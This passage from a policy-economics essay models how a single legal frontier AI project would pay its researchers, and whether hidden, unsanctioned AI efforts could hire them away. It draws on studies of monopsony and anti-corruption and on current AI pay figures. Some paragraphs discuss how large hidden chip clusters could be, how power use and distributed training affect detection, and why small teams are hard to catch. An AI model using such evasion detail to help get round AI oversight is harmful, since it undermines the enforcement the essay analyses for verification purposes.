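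The project could instead cancel deferred pay when someone resigns for any reason. A researcher who quit to join a hidden effort would then lose the $4 million for certain, and at a 5 per cent risk the minimum offer would be $5.6 million. But the rule would equally punish someone who left to teach at a university. It would make the project harder to leave, and less attractive to join for people who foresee that.

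### People who have already left

Former staff are cheaper to recruit than current staff. Suppose someone with no deferred pay at stake has left the project for a university post that pays $200,000. If *L* is $10 million and *c* is still $0.5 million, this person would accept anything above $1.2 million at a 5 per cent risk. A colleague still at the project with $4 million deferred would want $1.8 million.

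The other two terms may also fall. A university researcher has already given up the project's colleagues and computing power, so *c* might be only $100,000, the value of staying within the law. Someone with lower legal earnings also loses less income in prison, so *L* might be $6 million. At a 5 per cent risk, the minimum offer then drops to $600,000, the same as the project's legal salary.

| Researcher | 30% chance of detection | 5% chance | No chance |
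|---|---|---|---|
| At the project, no deferred pay | $4.1m | $1.6m | $1.1m |
| At the project, $4m deferred | $5.3m | $1.8m | $1.1m |
| At a university, *L* and *c* unchanged | $3.7m | $1.2m | $0.7m |
| At a university, lower *L* and *c* | $2.1m | $0.6m | $0.3m |

A project that saves money by employing fewer people therefore creates more potential recruits for unsanctioned efforts and lowers the pay each would accept. It could restore part of *L* by continuing to pay deferred sums to former staff for some years. This would work best where detection was fairly likely. A better legal job would help at any level of detection, because the condition includes all of *W* but only a fraction *p* of *L*.

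Recruiters for an unsanctioned effort would look for the exceptions among these people. For a researcher who thinks the ban is wrong, or who badly misses frontier work, *c* could be negative, and they might accept less than their legal salary. Even if almost everyone refused, a few dozen acceptances could staff a small team. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects criminalisation to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the estimate informal and speculative. If effort were proportional to headcount, this would be like cutting 5,000 technical staff to between 50 and 500. Scher's estimate is for a ban without a legal project, and such a project would employ some of these people and leave fewer available for illegal work.

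### High pay as a deterrent

The condition above applies to a researcher who gives up a legal salary to work full-time for an unsanctioned effort. A researcher could also stay at the project and secretly sell advice to such an effort, and could then lose the project's salary only if someone found out.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied the reasoning behind efficiency wages to police officers and other officials who might take bribes. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, gives a version in which detection costs an official the bribe as well as the higher salary. If the official earns *w*, could earn *v* elsewhere and risks detection with probability *p* after taking a bribe *b*, honesty and corruption are equally attractive when:

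*w* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*)

Rearranging gives the premium that the employer must pay above the outside option:

*w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*) / *p*

If an unsanctioned effort offered $1 million for secret advice and the chance of detection were 30 per cent, the project would have to pay at least $2.3 million above a researcher's outside option to deter them from accepting. At 5 per cent the premium would be $19 million, so high pay needs to be combined with reasonably good monitoring.

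Evidence from Buenos Aires hospitals, which Olken also discusses, fits that conclusion. Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies before and after a crackdown on corruption in 1996. Prices fell by 14.6 per cent in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and were still 9.7 per cent below their original level when monitoring eased. Better-paid procurement officers achieved significantly larger price falls only in the later, less intense phase. When the analysis left out monitoring, it found no evidence that higher wages deterred corruption. Pay may matter most under an intermediate level of monitoring, though hospital purchasing is very different from secret AI research.

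Detection also has to lead to a penalty. In an Indonesian experiment described by Olken, the government raised the chance of an audit for village road projects from 4 per cent to 100 per cent. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28 per cent to 19 per cent, but officials in audited villages gave more jobs to relatives. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) finds more generally that anti-corruption measures often weaken as officials discover other methods. The auditors in Indonesia found faults in 90 per cent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not prove theft. An inspector might likewise discover that a researcher had met a suspicious client but be unable to prove what they discussed. So *p* should be the chance that the researcher suffers the loss, which could be much lower than the chance of attracting suspicion.

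Becker and Stigler proposed selling the jobs to offset the cost of high salaries. New officials would pay an entry fee equal to the extra earnings they expected, so overall they would earn only the market rate. Deferred pay is similar, because staff accept less at the start in return for money that they can lose later. In principle, a large enough sum at stake could replace monitoring altogether. But Olken notes that high entry fees would tempt the state to dismiss people without cause to resell their jobs.

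Dickens, Katz and colleagues asked in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (1989) why real employers do not rely on such bonds. In their simplest model, a firm spends nothing on monitoring and has its workers post a bond that grows in proportion to 1/*p*. But real firms monitor heavily, and in 1983 about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Dickens and colleagues think the most plausible explanations are legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale.

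They also doubt that a neutral third party can make bonds safe for workers. Even if forfeited money went to charity, an employer could still threaten to declare a breach unless the worker accepted worse conditions. A project with a legal monopoly could make that threat to people with no other lawful frontier employer. An independent tribunal that decided forfeitures might reduce the danger, but staff would have to trust it.

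Penalties also need to increase with the severity of the offence. Dickens and colleagues, citing earlier work by Stigler, explain that someone who faces the maximum punishment for a minor theft might as well steal more. If a researcher faced the maximum penalty for one conversation with an unsanctioned effort, they would have little reason to refuse a full-time job there afterwards.

### High pay also trains more people

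High salaries attract people who may be no better suited to the work than to other jobs. *Property Rights, Corruption and the Allocation of Talent* (Acemoglu and Verdier, 1998) treats this as the main drawback of paying officials enough to keep them honest. In the model, the government cannot observe talent, so it chooses randomly among too many applicants and some people end up in the wrong occupation. The project could test applicants, which should reduce the problem, but a test of research ability would not reveal who wanted the job only for the money.

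A more specific objection is that if the project uses higher pay to expand, it teaches frontier methods to more people, and their high pay stops protecting the project once they leave. Suppose 1,000 researchers work there and 8 per cent, or 80 people, leave each year. In the earlier example, a raise from $1.8 million to $2.1 million attracted 26 per cent more staff. Even if the higher pay cut the leaving rate to 7 per cent, 88 of the 1,260 staff would leave each year.

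The objection is weaker at the start, when most of the extra recruits would already have frontier skills and would otherwise be outside the project. It becomes stronger as the project trains newcomers. Raising pay while keeping the number of posts fixed avoids the problem, because it reduces departures without training more people.

### What an unsanctioned effort could afford

An illegal employer will make these offers only if researchers are worth that much to it. As in the European costing, a researcher who makes a computing cluster 1 per cent more productive is worth more in a larger cluster. If each chip costs $40,000 including its share of the building and power supply, the improvement is worth $400,000 in a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, $4 million in one of 10,000 and $40 million in one of 100,000. On these invented figures, an employer with the smallest cluster could not afford the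 $1.6 million that a project researcher would want at a 5 per cent risk. One with the middle cluster could afford that but not quite $4.1 million. A researcher who could make a small cluster 10 per cent more productive would be worth ten times as much, so employers with small clusters might still bid for a few exceptional people.

Some useful research needs very little computing power. Scher cites a finding by Barnett that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the equivalent of eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a small team could produce promising ideas without being able to tell which ones work at that scale. The team would also need far more chips to use its ideas to train a frontier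 model.

Estimates of how many chips an illegal effort could hide are rough. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), public information can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. That is an upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, and gathering so many chips in one place would be a further difficulty. The paper concludes that a facility with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide but can't be ruled out.

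A secret training effort is difficult to detect partly because its electricity use may not stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and counts roughly 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. It also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might generate the power secretly. Computing performance per watt has been improving about 1.6-fold a year, and three more years at that rate would reduce the demand for the same computing to about 32 megawatts. An effort could also spread training over many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies as a growing problem for inspectors.

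A larger team also has more people who might talk. If each member of a hidden team independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a year, a team of five would face a risk of about 5 per cent and a team of 35 a risk of about 30 per cent. At the minimum offers for project staff without deferred pay, the five would cost $8 million a year and the 35 about $144 million, which is 18 times as much for seven times as many people. Rewards for whistleblowers would make the cost rise even faster with team size. Scher suggests modelling them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects.

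Governments could also raise the risk of being caught at the moment of hiring. Scher proposes tracing payments and using sting operations, in which officials pose as illegal recruiters. Suppose one offer in five is a sting and genuine offers carry a 5 per cent chance of detection. Someone who accepts an offer then has a 24 per cent chance of being caught, and the minimum offer a project researcher would accept rises from $1.6 million to $3.5 million. By comparison, $4 million of deferred pay would raise that minimum by only $200,000 at a 5 per cent risk.

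A state could pay for work that a company would find unprofitable, because it might value a secret lead over its rivals or fear that one of them already had a hidden project. Salaries would be a small part of its costs, as they are at a legal project. A hundred researchers at $5.3 million each would cost $530 million a year, compared with $4 billion for 100,000 chips at the assumed price. A state could also lower *L* by running the project on its own territory, where it could protect staff from local prosecution. Scher expects that computing power would be the only necessary input if AI systems came to do most of the research, so a shortage of researchers would then limit such a project less.

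### Open efforts in countries that have not joined

If it could obtain the chips, an open effort in a non-member country could build large data centres and offer colleagues and computing power closer to the project's. Its staff would break no local law, so their chance of punishment there might be close to zero. On the earlier figures, a project researcher without deferred pay would accept anything above $1.1 million, and the university researcher anything above $700,000. A researcher returning home to that country might accept still less.

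When an illegal effort operates openly, the project can also see who joins it. The project could cancel their deferred pay, and member governments could freeze their assets or prosecute them if they returned. A researcher with $4 million deferred would be certain to lose it, and so would want at least $5.1 million to move for one year. The deferred pay raises the minimum offer by the full $4 million, compared with only $200,000 when the effort is well hidden. But the researcher loses it only once, so over a five-year contract it adds $800,000 a year. That brings the minimum offer to $1.9 million a year, plus whatever the researcher would want in return for being unable to go home.

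## Measured effects when employers stop competing

The calculations so far used invented elasticities. Economists have estimated real ones for other occupations, but simple comparisons of pay and staff numbers are misleading because each affects the other. A hospital that gets busier may raise pay and hire more nurses at the same time, while a hospital that nurses dislike may pay more and still have fewer of them. The more convincing studies therefore use outside changes, such as a law that reset one employer's pay, a merger, or an investigation that ended an agreement between employers.

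### Pay changes at one employer

Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010), in *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?*, studied nurses at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Until 1991 the department used a national pay scale with only minor local adjustments. In San Francisco in 1990, a new nurse earned $14.00 an hour at a veterans' hospital and $16.30 at other hospitals. In Milwaukee the veterans' hospital paid $11.65, slightly more than the $11.20 its competitors paid. A new law then tied pay at each veterans' hospital to a survey of local wages. Hospitals paying below the local rate raised their pay at once, and the others froze theirs until the market caught up. The department's central office covered the cost, and nearly all the hospitals were short of nurses, so they could hire the people whom higher pay attracted.

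The study compared 155 veterans' hospitals and 1,179 others between 1990 and 1992. When a hospital's pay rose by 10 per cent relative to its two nearest competitors, its nursing staff grew by between 0 and 2 per cent, an elasticity of 0 to 0.2. The upper limits of the main estimates were no higher than 0.5. When a veterans' hospital raised pay by 10 per cent, other hospitals within 15 miles raised theirs by about 2 per cent, and those 15 to 30 miles away by about 1 per cent.

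Taken literally, an elasticity of 0.1 would mean that nurses were worth about ten times their pay. Staiger and colleagues don't believe this, because nurses have more time to change jobs over a decade than over two years. They had no data after 1992, so their long-run estimate depends heavily on an assumption that supply would eventually be unlimited. With that assumption and a 5 per cent annual discount rate, nurses' marginal product is about 50 per cent above their wage, a markdown of one-third.

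The estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. It uses starting pay, which the law may have raised more than the pay of experienced nurses, and hospitals might have offset the raises by offering less flexible schedules. Torberg Falch, an economist who studied a similar case in Norway, objects that some hospitals may not have wanted more nurses, which would make staff numbers a poor measure of how many nurses were willing to work there. Staiger and colleagues also point out that veterans' hospitals are unusual workplaces because they are run by the federal government and treat a distinctive group of patients. Nurses who choose them may not care much about wages elsewhere. The same could be true of people who join an international AI project for its mission.

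*The Elasticity of Labor Supply at the Establishment Level* (Falch, 2010) estimates how the number of teachers willing to work at a school responds to pay. Norwegian teachers' pay depended only on their education and experience, except in the three northernmost counties, where the central government paid about 10 per cent extra at schools with severe shortages. A school could employ someone without a teaching certificate only if no certified teacher applied, so the number of certified teachers at a school with uncertified staff was the number willing to work there at the current pay. Falch followed schools as they gained and lost the premium between 1995 and 2001, and estimated an elasticity of about 1.4, with most versions of the analysis giving between 1.0 and 1.9.

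Falch's estimates imply that if the schools teaching half of a district's pupils raise pay by 10 per cent, they gain 12.8 per cent more certified teachers and the other schools lose 3.8 per cent. If every school in the district raises pay by 10 per cent, they can't recruit from one another, and supply rises by only 9 per cent. The elasticity of supply is about 1.7 for a single school but 0.9 for the whole district.

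If AI researchers responded like these teachers, and each had a marginal product of $3 million, the pay formula would give $1.87 million under competing employers and $1.42 million under one, a fall of 24 per cent. But the estimate of the loss at neighbouring schools is imprecise. Some of the additional teachers also probably came from other districts, whereas a sole employer of the whole occupation would have no other employers to recruit from.

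Schools that have a bad year often recover without help, which could make the premium look more effective than it was. Falch checked this in the rest of Norway, where a shortage did not bring higher pay. He found almost no recovery with one method, and with another a recovery less than half as large as the apparent effect of the premium. The estimate could also be too low, because few teachers would move house for a raise that might not last. Of the 81 schools in the main sample that ever paid the premium, 36 did so in only one of the six years.

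Two later papers measured the same premium's effects on resignations and recruitment separately. Falch (2011) found that it cut the probability of voluntary resignation by six percentage points, and Falch (2017) found that it raised the recruitment rate by six to seven points. If researchers behaved the same way, about half the staff the project lost through low pay would be people who never joined. In the first years, most of those people would already have frontier skills from an existing lab. Later, many would be graduates who had never learned those skills, so an unsanctioned effort would gain less by hiring them.

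*Monopsony in the Low-Wage Labor Market?* (Matsudaira, 2014) found a very different result for nurse aides in nursing homes, using a state law that set minimum staffing levels. Homes below the minimum had to hire more aides, and they did so without raising pay relative to their competitors. If the supply of aides to each home had been limited, they would have had to raise it. This fits perfect competition in the simple model, although Matsudaira warns that the result is more ambiguous in more complicated models. Aides need much less training than registered nurses and can move fairly easily between employers, so this result is a poor guide to the labor market for people with a rare skill.

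When California imposed a staffing requirement on hospitals, nurses' wages rose. According to the conference paper *Direct and Indirect Consequences of Legislating Labor Demand in the Hospital Sector*, the higher pay drew nurses to the state and affected employers outside hospitals. The contrast with nursing homes may be due to hospital nurses' greater skill, and may also be due to the number of employers involved. One nursing home can hire from another nearby, but a whole sector that needs more staff has to attract them from elsewhere. A sole AI project that wanted to expand would be in the same position as the hospital sector.

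### Averages across many studies

Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, collected 1,320 estimates of the elasticity of labour supply to a single firm from 53 studies. Of these, 1,140 mostly measure how staff numbers, resignations or recruitment respond to pay. Their median is about 1.4, the same as Falch's result for teachers, and implies that workers receive 58 per cent of their marginal product. The other 180 measure how pay responds to staff numbers. Their median implies an elasticity of around 14, at which workers receive 93 per cent of their marginal product.

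Part of this gap is probably error. Manning argued that a workplace can become more popular for reasons researchers don't observe and gain staff without raising pay, which makes the supply of workers look more abundant than it is. The gap is smaller in studies that use a convincing outside change, as it should be if Manning is right, but it doesn't disappear.

The methods may also measure different things. Sokolova and Sorensen discuss Tucker's suggestion that employers have less power over new recruits than over existing staff. A recruit can compare several offers, while someone who has been in a job for years has skills that fit that employer and knows what they would miss if they left. If Tucker is right, the project might have to pay well to attract researchers but could then let their salaries fall behind. Applicants who foresaw this would want a commitment on future raises before joining.

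In the published version of the study, Sokolova and Sorensen (2021) suggest another explanation, which is that labour market institutions may prevent firms from using much of their power. Minimum wages and union contracts are examples, and employers may also worry that staff will consider a pay cut unfair. In that case, 42 per cent would be closer to what employers could take and 7 per cent closer to what they do take.

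Researchers also tend to leave out results that look wrong. A negative elasticity would mean that higher pay drives workers away, and Sokolova and Sorensen estimate that negative results are over 20 times less likely to be published than positive, statistically significant ones. Some of the missing results would be chance errors in markets where the true elasticity is low. Leaving them out raises the average estimate, so employers may have more power than the published estimates imply.

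Sokolova and Sorensen excluded estimates for whole labour markets, although a sole employer would face the elasticity of the whole market. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) surveys both kinds of estimate and reports typical elasticities of 2 to 6 for one firm and 0.5 to 5 for a market. It also reports a typical markdown of 15 to 50 per cent of the wage, which is about 13 to 33 per cent of marginal product.

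### Mergers and agreements not to recruit

A merger removes an employer without changing what workers can legally do. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2021) compared pay growth at hospitals involved in 84 US mergers between 2000 and 2010 with pay growth in places without a merger. Most mergers had no detectable effect. Four years after the mergers that increased local concentration the most, nurses and pharmacy workers were earning 6.8 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and skilled non-medical staff, such as administrators, were earning 4 per cent less. These mergers had no clear effect on the pay of less skilled workers, such as cafeteria staff, who can do similar work for many other employers.

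This pattern supports the idea that losing a potential employer matters most to people whose skills are useful in only one industry. Frontier researchers might be more like the nurses, though a good programmer has more alternatives than a pharmacy technician. The main weakness of this evidence is that hospitals choose to merge, and one in financial trouble might have held down pay even without merging. However, it is hard to see why financial trouble would have affected the pay of nurses and not cafeteria staff.

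Allegretto and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monopsony in Professional Labor Markets*, also found that in smaller metropolitan areas, each increase of 0.1 in their measure of hospital consolidation was associated with $0.70 less growth in nurses' real hourly pay. One would expect this if nurses in small cities have fewer hospitals to choose from.

Economists usually measure concentration with an index that adds up the squares of each employer's share of the workforce. Four equal AI labs would have an index of 0.25. If two of them merged and nobody changed jobs, the index would rise to 0.375, while a ban that left only one employer would raise it to 1. In the Cournot model, the average markdown as a share of the wage equals this index divided by the occupation's elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, the markdown would be 17 per cent of the wage with four labs, 25 per cent after the merger and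 67 per cent with a single employer. A study of ordinary mergers therefore covers only a small part of the change a ban would cause.

Higher concentration does not always mean lower pay. Azar and Marinescu note that a dominant firm may have grown because it became more productive, and it could then pay more despite a larger markdown. A single AI project might also pay more if access to the combined chips of several labs made each researcher more productive.

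The closest case by occupation comes from Silicon Valley, where Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and several other companies secretly agreed not to recruit one another's staff. The US Department of Justice investigated the agreements and ended them. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2021) used salaries that employees reported to the website Glassdoor to compare these companies with other technology firms, before and after the investigation. It concluded that the agreements had lowered salaries by 5.6 per cent on average, and had also reduced stock bonuses and job satisfaction.

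The 5.6 per cent effect is much smaller than the 30 per cent fall in the earlier example of four labs and one employer, but the agreements also removed much less competition. They mainly stopped recruiters from approaching people. An engineer at Apple could still apply to Google, or join one of the many technology companies without such agreements. Those companies may also have paid a little less while the agreements lasted, in which case a comparison with them would understate the effect. The people who report their salaries to a website may also not be typical.

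An unexpected call from another lab gives an AI researcher both a possible job and information about what they are worth. A ban would stop those calls and make it illegal to take the job. Gibson's figure is therefore better read as a rough minimum for the effect on pay of losing rival labs than as a forecast. Even that assumes the project would want to use its power over pay.

### Specialists and their other occupations

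A doctorate and a national reputation don't necessarily protect someone from an employer's power to hold down pay. Goolsbee and Syverson (2019), in *Monopsony Power in Higher Education*, estimated how much American universities had to raise pay when their own need for academic staff increased. They found that universities had significant power over tenure-track staff, rising with rank up to full professor, but none over staff outside the tenure track.

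This may seem surprising, since full professors can move between cities and collect outside offers. One plausible explanation is that senior posts differ more from one another. A professor who moves gives up colleagues, a laboratory and perhaps a partner's job, while teaching a course on a short contract is similar at many institutions. An AI researcher with a well-matched team and a large computing budget would have similar reasons to stay. Like the studies of nurses and teachers, though, this one measures one employer's power while many others are hiring, so it does not show what would happen if all universities became one employer.

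In *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, Schubert, Stansbury and Taska come closer to that problem because they examine where workers go when they leave an occupation. They used about 16 million American résumés to measure how often people moved between each pair of occupations, then combined this with job vacancy data to estimate how employer concentration affected wages. To separate the effect of concentration from that of other local conditions, they used the nationwide growth of large firms, which affects some cities more than others.

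Employer concentration lowered wages on average, and lowered them much more in occupations that people rarely left for a different one. A registered nurse in a city with one hospital system, for instance, has few other occupations that use a nursing licence, while a sales assistant can move into many other occupations. Wages rose when jobs in the occupations people moved to paid better.

The method would be useful for the AI labour market, but past job moves could be misleading there. While frontier labs pay several times as much as other employers, few researchers have a reason to leave the field. A résumé listing ten years at AI labs doesn't show whether the researcher could have worked at a trading firm. After a ban, many researchers might have better alternatives than their earlier moves suggested. But hundreds of specialists looking for the same jobs at once might not all find one at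 the salary a single person could get today.

### Bans on non-compete clauses

Having rival employers doesn't help workers whose contracts bar them from joining one. In 2008 Oregon banned non-compete clauses for most workers paid by the hour. *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Lipsitz and Starr, 2022) compared these workers with similar ones elsewhere and with salaried workers in Oregon. The ban raised hourly pay by 2 to 3 per cent on average and increased movement between jobs.

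Only a minority of hourly workers had signed a noncompete clause. If the whole benefit had gone to them, their pay would have risen by 14 to 21 per cent. Lipsitz and Starr consider this estimate too high, because employers who have to compete for some workers may also raise pay for others. The ban also took effect at the start of a deep recession, which may have affected Oregon differently from the comparison states.

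Hawaii's 2015 ban on noncompete clauses is more relevant by occupation, because it applied to technology workers. In *Locked In?* (2022), Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the ban increased job mobility by about 11 per cent and pay for new hires by about 4 per cent. Using employment records from 30 states, they also found that technology workers in states that enforced the clauses more strictly stayed in their jobs longer and earned less, and that the difference in earnings lasted after they changed jobs. Hawaii's technology industry is small and far from the main centres, so a ban in a state with a larger one might have had a different effect.

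Mobility and pay probably rise together because workers who are free to leave can use outside offers to bargain for more. Workers may also accept a non-compete clause without asking for anything in return, because they don't notice it or don't expect to want another job in the same industry.

A clause like MAGIC's would add little at the project unless it also barred former staff from legal AI companies, because the law would already bar them from frontier development elsewhere. In the earlier example, a clause that reduced the elasticity from 1.5 to 1 lowered the best salary for the project to offer by 17 per cent. The Hawaiian result is much smaller, but most technology workers there could already choose among employers, and not all had signed a clause.

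### Fixed pay and the quality of work

Low pay can harm an employer even when all its posts are filled, if the people who fill them are less able or less experienced. Nurses in English public hospitals earn similar salaries across the country, while pay in other jobs varies a great deal. *Can Pay Regulation Kill?* (Propper and Van Reenen, 2010) used several years of hospital records to examine what happened when local pay outside nursing rose. It measured quality by the death rate among patients admitted with a heart attack. A 10 per cent increase in outside wages was associated with a 7 per cent increase in that rate, for example from 20 to 21.4 deaths per 100 patients.

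Propper and Van Reenen's explanation is that hospitals in expensive areas cannot raise salaries enough to keep experienced nurses, so they have more vacancies and rely more on temporary agency staff. Emergency heart-attack care is a good test because patients usually go to the nearest hospital and small delays can be fatal. Areas with fast-rising wages may differ in other ways that affect deaths, such as how ill their patients are, and the statistical controls may not remove every such difference.

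The other public employers in these studies had similar problems, though none was trying to profit from low pay. Norwegian schools that could not attract certified teachers hired uncertified ones, and American veterans' hospitals left nursing posts empty. The veterans' hospitals' national pay scale put starting pay 14 per cent below that of other hospitals in San Francisco and 4 per cent above it in Milwaukee.

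An international project could easily adopt a flat scale too, because member countries might object if one nationality or speciality earned far more than another. Experienced staff would then be harder to keep whenever pay rose in finance or in AI work that was still legal. The losses might not show up in headcount if enough less experienced people were willing to replace them. A ban would lower outside pay for frontier skills at first, so the project would not need to match what the labs pay today. But pay for below-threshold work could rise later, and the flat scale might not keep up.

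The effect at an AI project would probably not be the same size as in England. Hospitals can measure deaths, and an inexperienced nurse affects patients within hours. At an AI project, the damage might be to a security check or a safety test, where a mistake could go unnoticed for years. Researchers also work in teams that can sometimes catch a colleague's error. The reason for the decline seems more likely to apply, since a fixed salary is least attractive to the people with the best alternatives.

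### The markdowns these results imply

The table uses the pay formula to convert the elasticities into markdowns, then into salaries for someone with a marginal product of $3 million. For the veterans' hospitals and Azar and Marinescu's range for one firm, it instead uses the markdowns the studies report. Norwegian schools did not set their own pay, so their figures show what an employer with that elasticity would choose if it maximized its surplus.

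| Evidence | Elasticity | Markdown | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsudaira, nurse aides | Very high | Near 0% | About $3m |
| Sokolova and Sorensen, median when pay responds to staff numbers | 14 | 7% | $2.8m |
| Azar and Marinescu, typical range for one firm | 2 to 6 | 13–33% | $2.0m–$2.6m |
| Staiger and colleagues, nurses at one hospital | 0.1 in the short run | 33% | $2.0m |
| Falch, teachers at one school | 1.4 | 42% | $1.75m |
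| Falch, teachers in a whole district | 0.9 | 53% | $1.42m |
| Azar and Marinescu, typical range for a whole market | 0.5 to 5 | 17–67% | $1.0m–$2.5m |

A sole employer belongs in one of the last two rows, and the final row leaves the size of the pay cut very uncertain. If competing labs each faced an elasticity of 6, they would pay $2.57 million. Replacing them with one employer would cut pay by 3 per cent if the occupation's elasticity were 5, and by 61 per cent if it were 0.5. The markdown could also be smaller than the formula predicts, because the project might want to fill its posts or keep people from joining unsanctioned efforts.

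Even the market-wide estimates come from places where people could lawfully do the same work for someone else. A teacher in northern Norway could move to a school in Oslo, and a nurse could move to another city after a merger. Such moves raise the measured elasticity, but they would not be open to a researcher who wanted to continue frontier development. On the other hand, many AI researchers have savings, as well as mathematical skills that other industries value, so they might be readier to leave their occupation than nurses or teachers are. These two differences affect the elasticity in opposite directions, and the studies offer no good way to tell which effect is larger.

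The size of the change is also outside the range of the samples. Teachers were responding to raises of about 10 per cent, and an elasticity measured on a small raise may not apply to a salary cut of 30 or 60 per cent. Some people who would tolerate a small cut might change careers over a large one. A few occupations have come closer to having a single employer, including baseball when the reserve clause tied each player to one club, but they employed far fewer people than nursing or teaching.

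Losing the last rival might also lower pay far more than losing earlier ones. Azar and Marinescu describe a model in which two employers with identical jobs keep outbidding each other until workers receive their full marginal product. If one employer closed, pay would fall from the competitive level straight to the monopsony level. Azar and Marinescu note that economists generally consider this model unrealistic for labour markets, because jobs differ and workers don't hear about every vacancy. Still, two frontier labs that want the same few people may fit the model better than two hospitals do, and none of the mergers in these studies left a whole occupation with only one employer.

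## What records show about the AI job market today

How much researchers would lose under a single employer depends on what they earn now and who else would hire them. News stories can be misleading about current pay because the number in a headline may be a salary, a bundle of shares or an offer that nobody accepted.

### Salaries, shares and disputed offers

Base salaries are the best-documented part of pay. US companies must report the salary to the government when they want to employ a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, and Business Insider analysed these filings for about 80 jobs at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore, filings show* reports the results. Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train models by rewarding good answers, had base salaries between $112,778 and $500,000. Salaries for "members of technical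 staff", a title that can cover both new researchers and senior executives, ranged from $133,952 to $1.38 million. Only two salaries exceeded $1 million. The filings cover only visa holders and leave out bonuses and shares.

Shares can be worth far more than salary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received almost $18 million in 2025, of which about $654,000 was salary, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A founder's pay is a poor guide to a researcher's, but Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports an average cost of more than $100,000 per employee per month, or over $1.2 million a year. Most staff probably receive less than that, because a few very large awards would pull up the average.

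The highest figures are the least certain. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million to sign and even more in yearly pay. Segye Ilbo's *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전* reports that people at Meta called it an exaggeration to treat this as a typical offer, and that Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta, denied receiving such a bonus. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesman also denied that anyone had received one and described the figure as a total of several kinds of pay. But Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real. Neither OpenAI nor Meta is a neutral source, because Altman was trying to keep the people Meta wanted and Meta had reason to play down what it might pay the next recruit.

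Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's general-purpose AI models, left for Meta after it reportedly offered him more than $200 million over several years. If the period was four years, that is more than $50 million a year. The reported total does not separate cash from shares or show what conditions Pang must meet to receive all of it.

Pay in China also drops steeply below the top. The table shows the pay tiers that recruiters and employees described to the Chinese outlet 36Kr, whose article 华尔街见闻 ran as *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Dollar amounts are converted at about 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

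| Group | Package | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | Over 100m yuan a year ($13.9m) | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known specialists | Over 10m yuan a year ($1.4m) | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5m yuan a year or more ($0.7m) | Dozens at each company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2m to 3m yuan a year ($280,000–$420,000) | The largest group of staff |
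| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day ($700–$830) | No estimate |

One new ByteDance employee described a 6 million yuan package of cash, a bonus, ByteDance options and "Doubao shares", which the company gives only to staff in its AI businesses. According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), core training specialists commonly get 10 million yuan or more after three to five years. Recruiters told the outlet Tech Planet that an offer below 20 million yuan would no longer tempt a senior researcher at DeepSeek. Almost all the Chinese figures come from recruiters and unnamed staff, and recruiters benefit when employers believe pay is high.

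According to the Chinese reporting, some newcomers take an offer from one company to its closest rival and get a higher one without an interview. To discourage this, some employers pay a signing bonus of three months' salary to recruits who start within a week, two months' salary to those who start within two weeks, and nothing to those who start after three weeks. A sole legal employer would not need these deadlines because it would have no legal rivals to outbid it.

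### Savings as an outside option

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus put stock option holders' paper gains at $119 billion on 30 September. About $73 billion of that was on vested options, which the holders had worked long enough to exercise. The company had about 5,300 employees at the time, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

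The prospectus does not disclose how the wealth is divided, and outside estimates disagree. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested shares before tax. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 96 per cent of the staff have more than $1 million, as Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports, and that about 600 people have more than $100 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives an earlier Hill estimate of only about 50 people above $100 million. A change in the share price is unlikely to explain this twelvefold difference. Reuters could not verify the estimates it reported from either firm.

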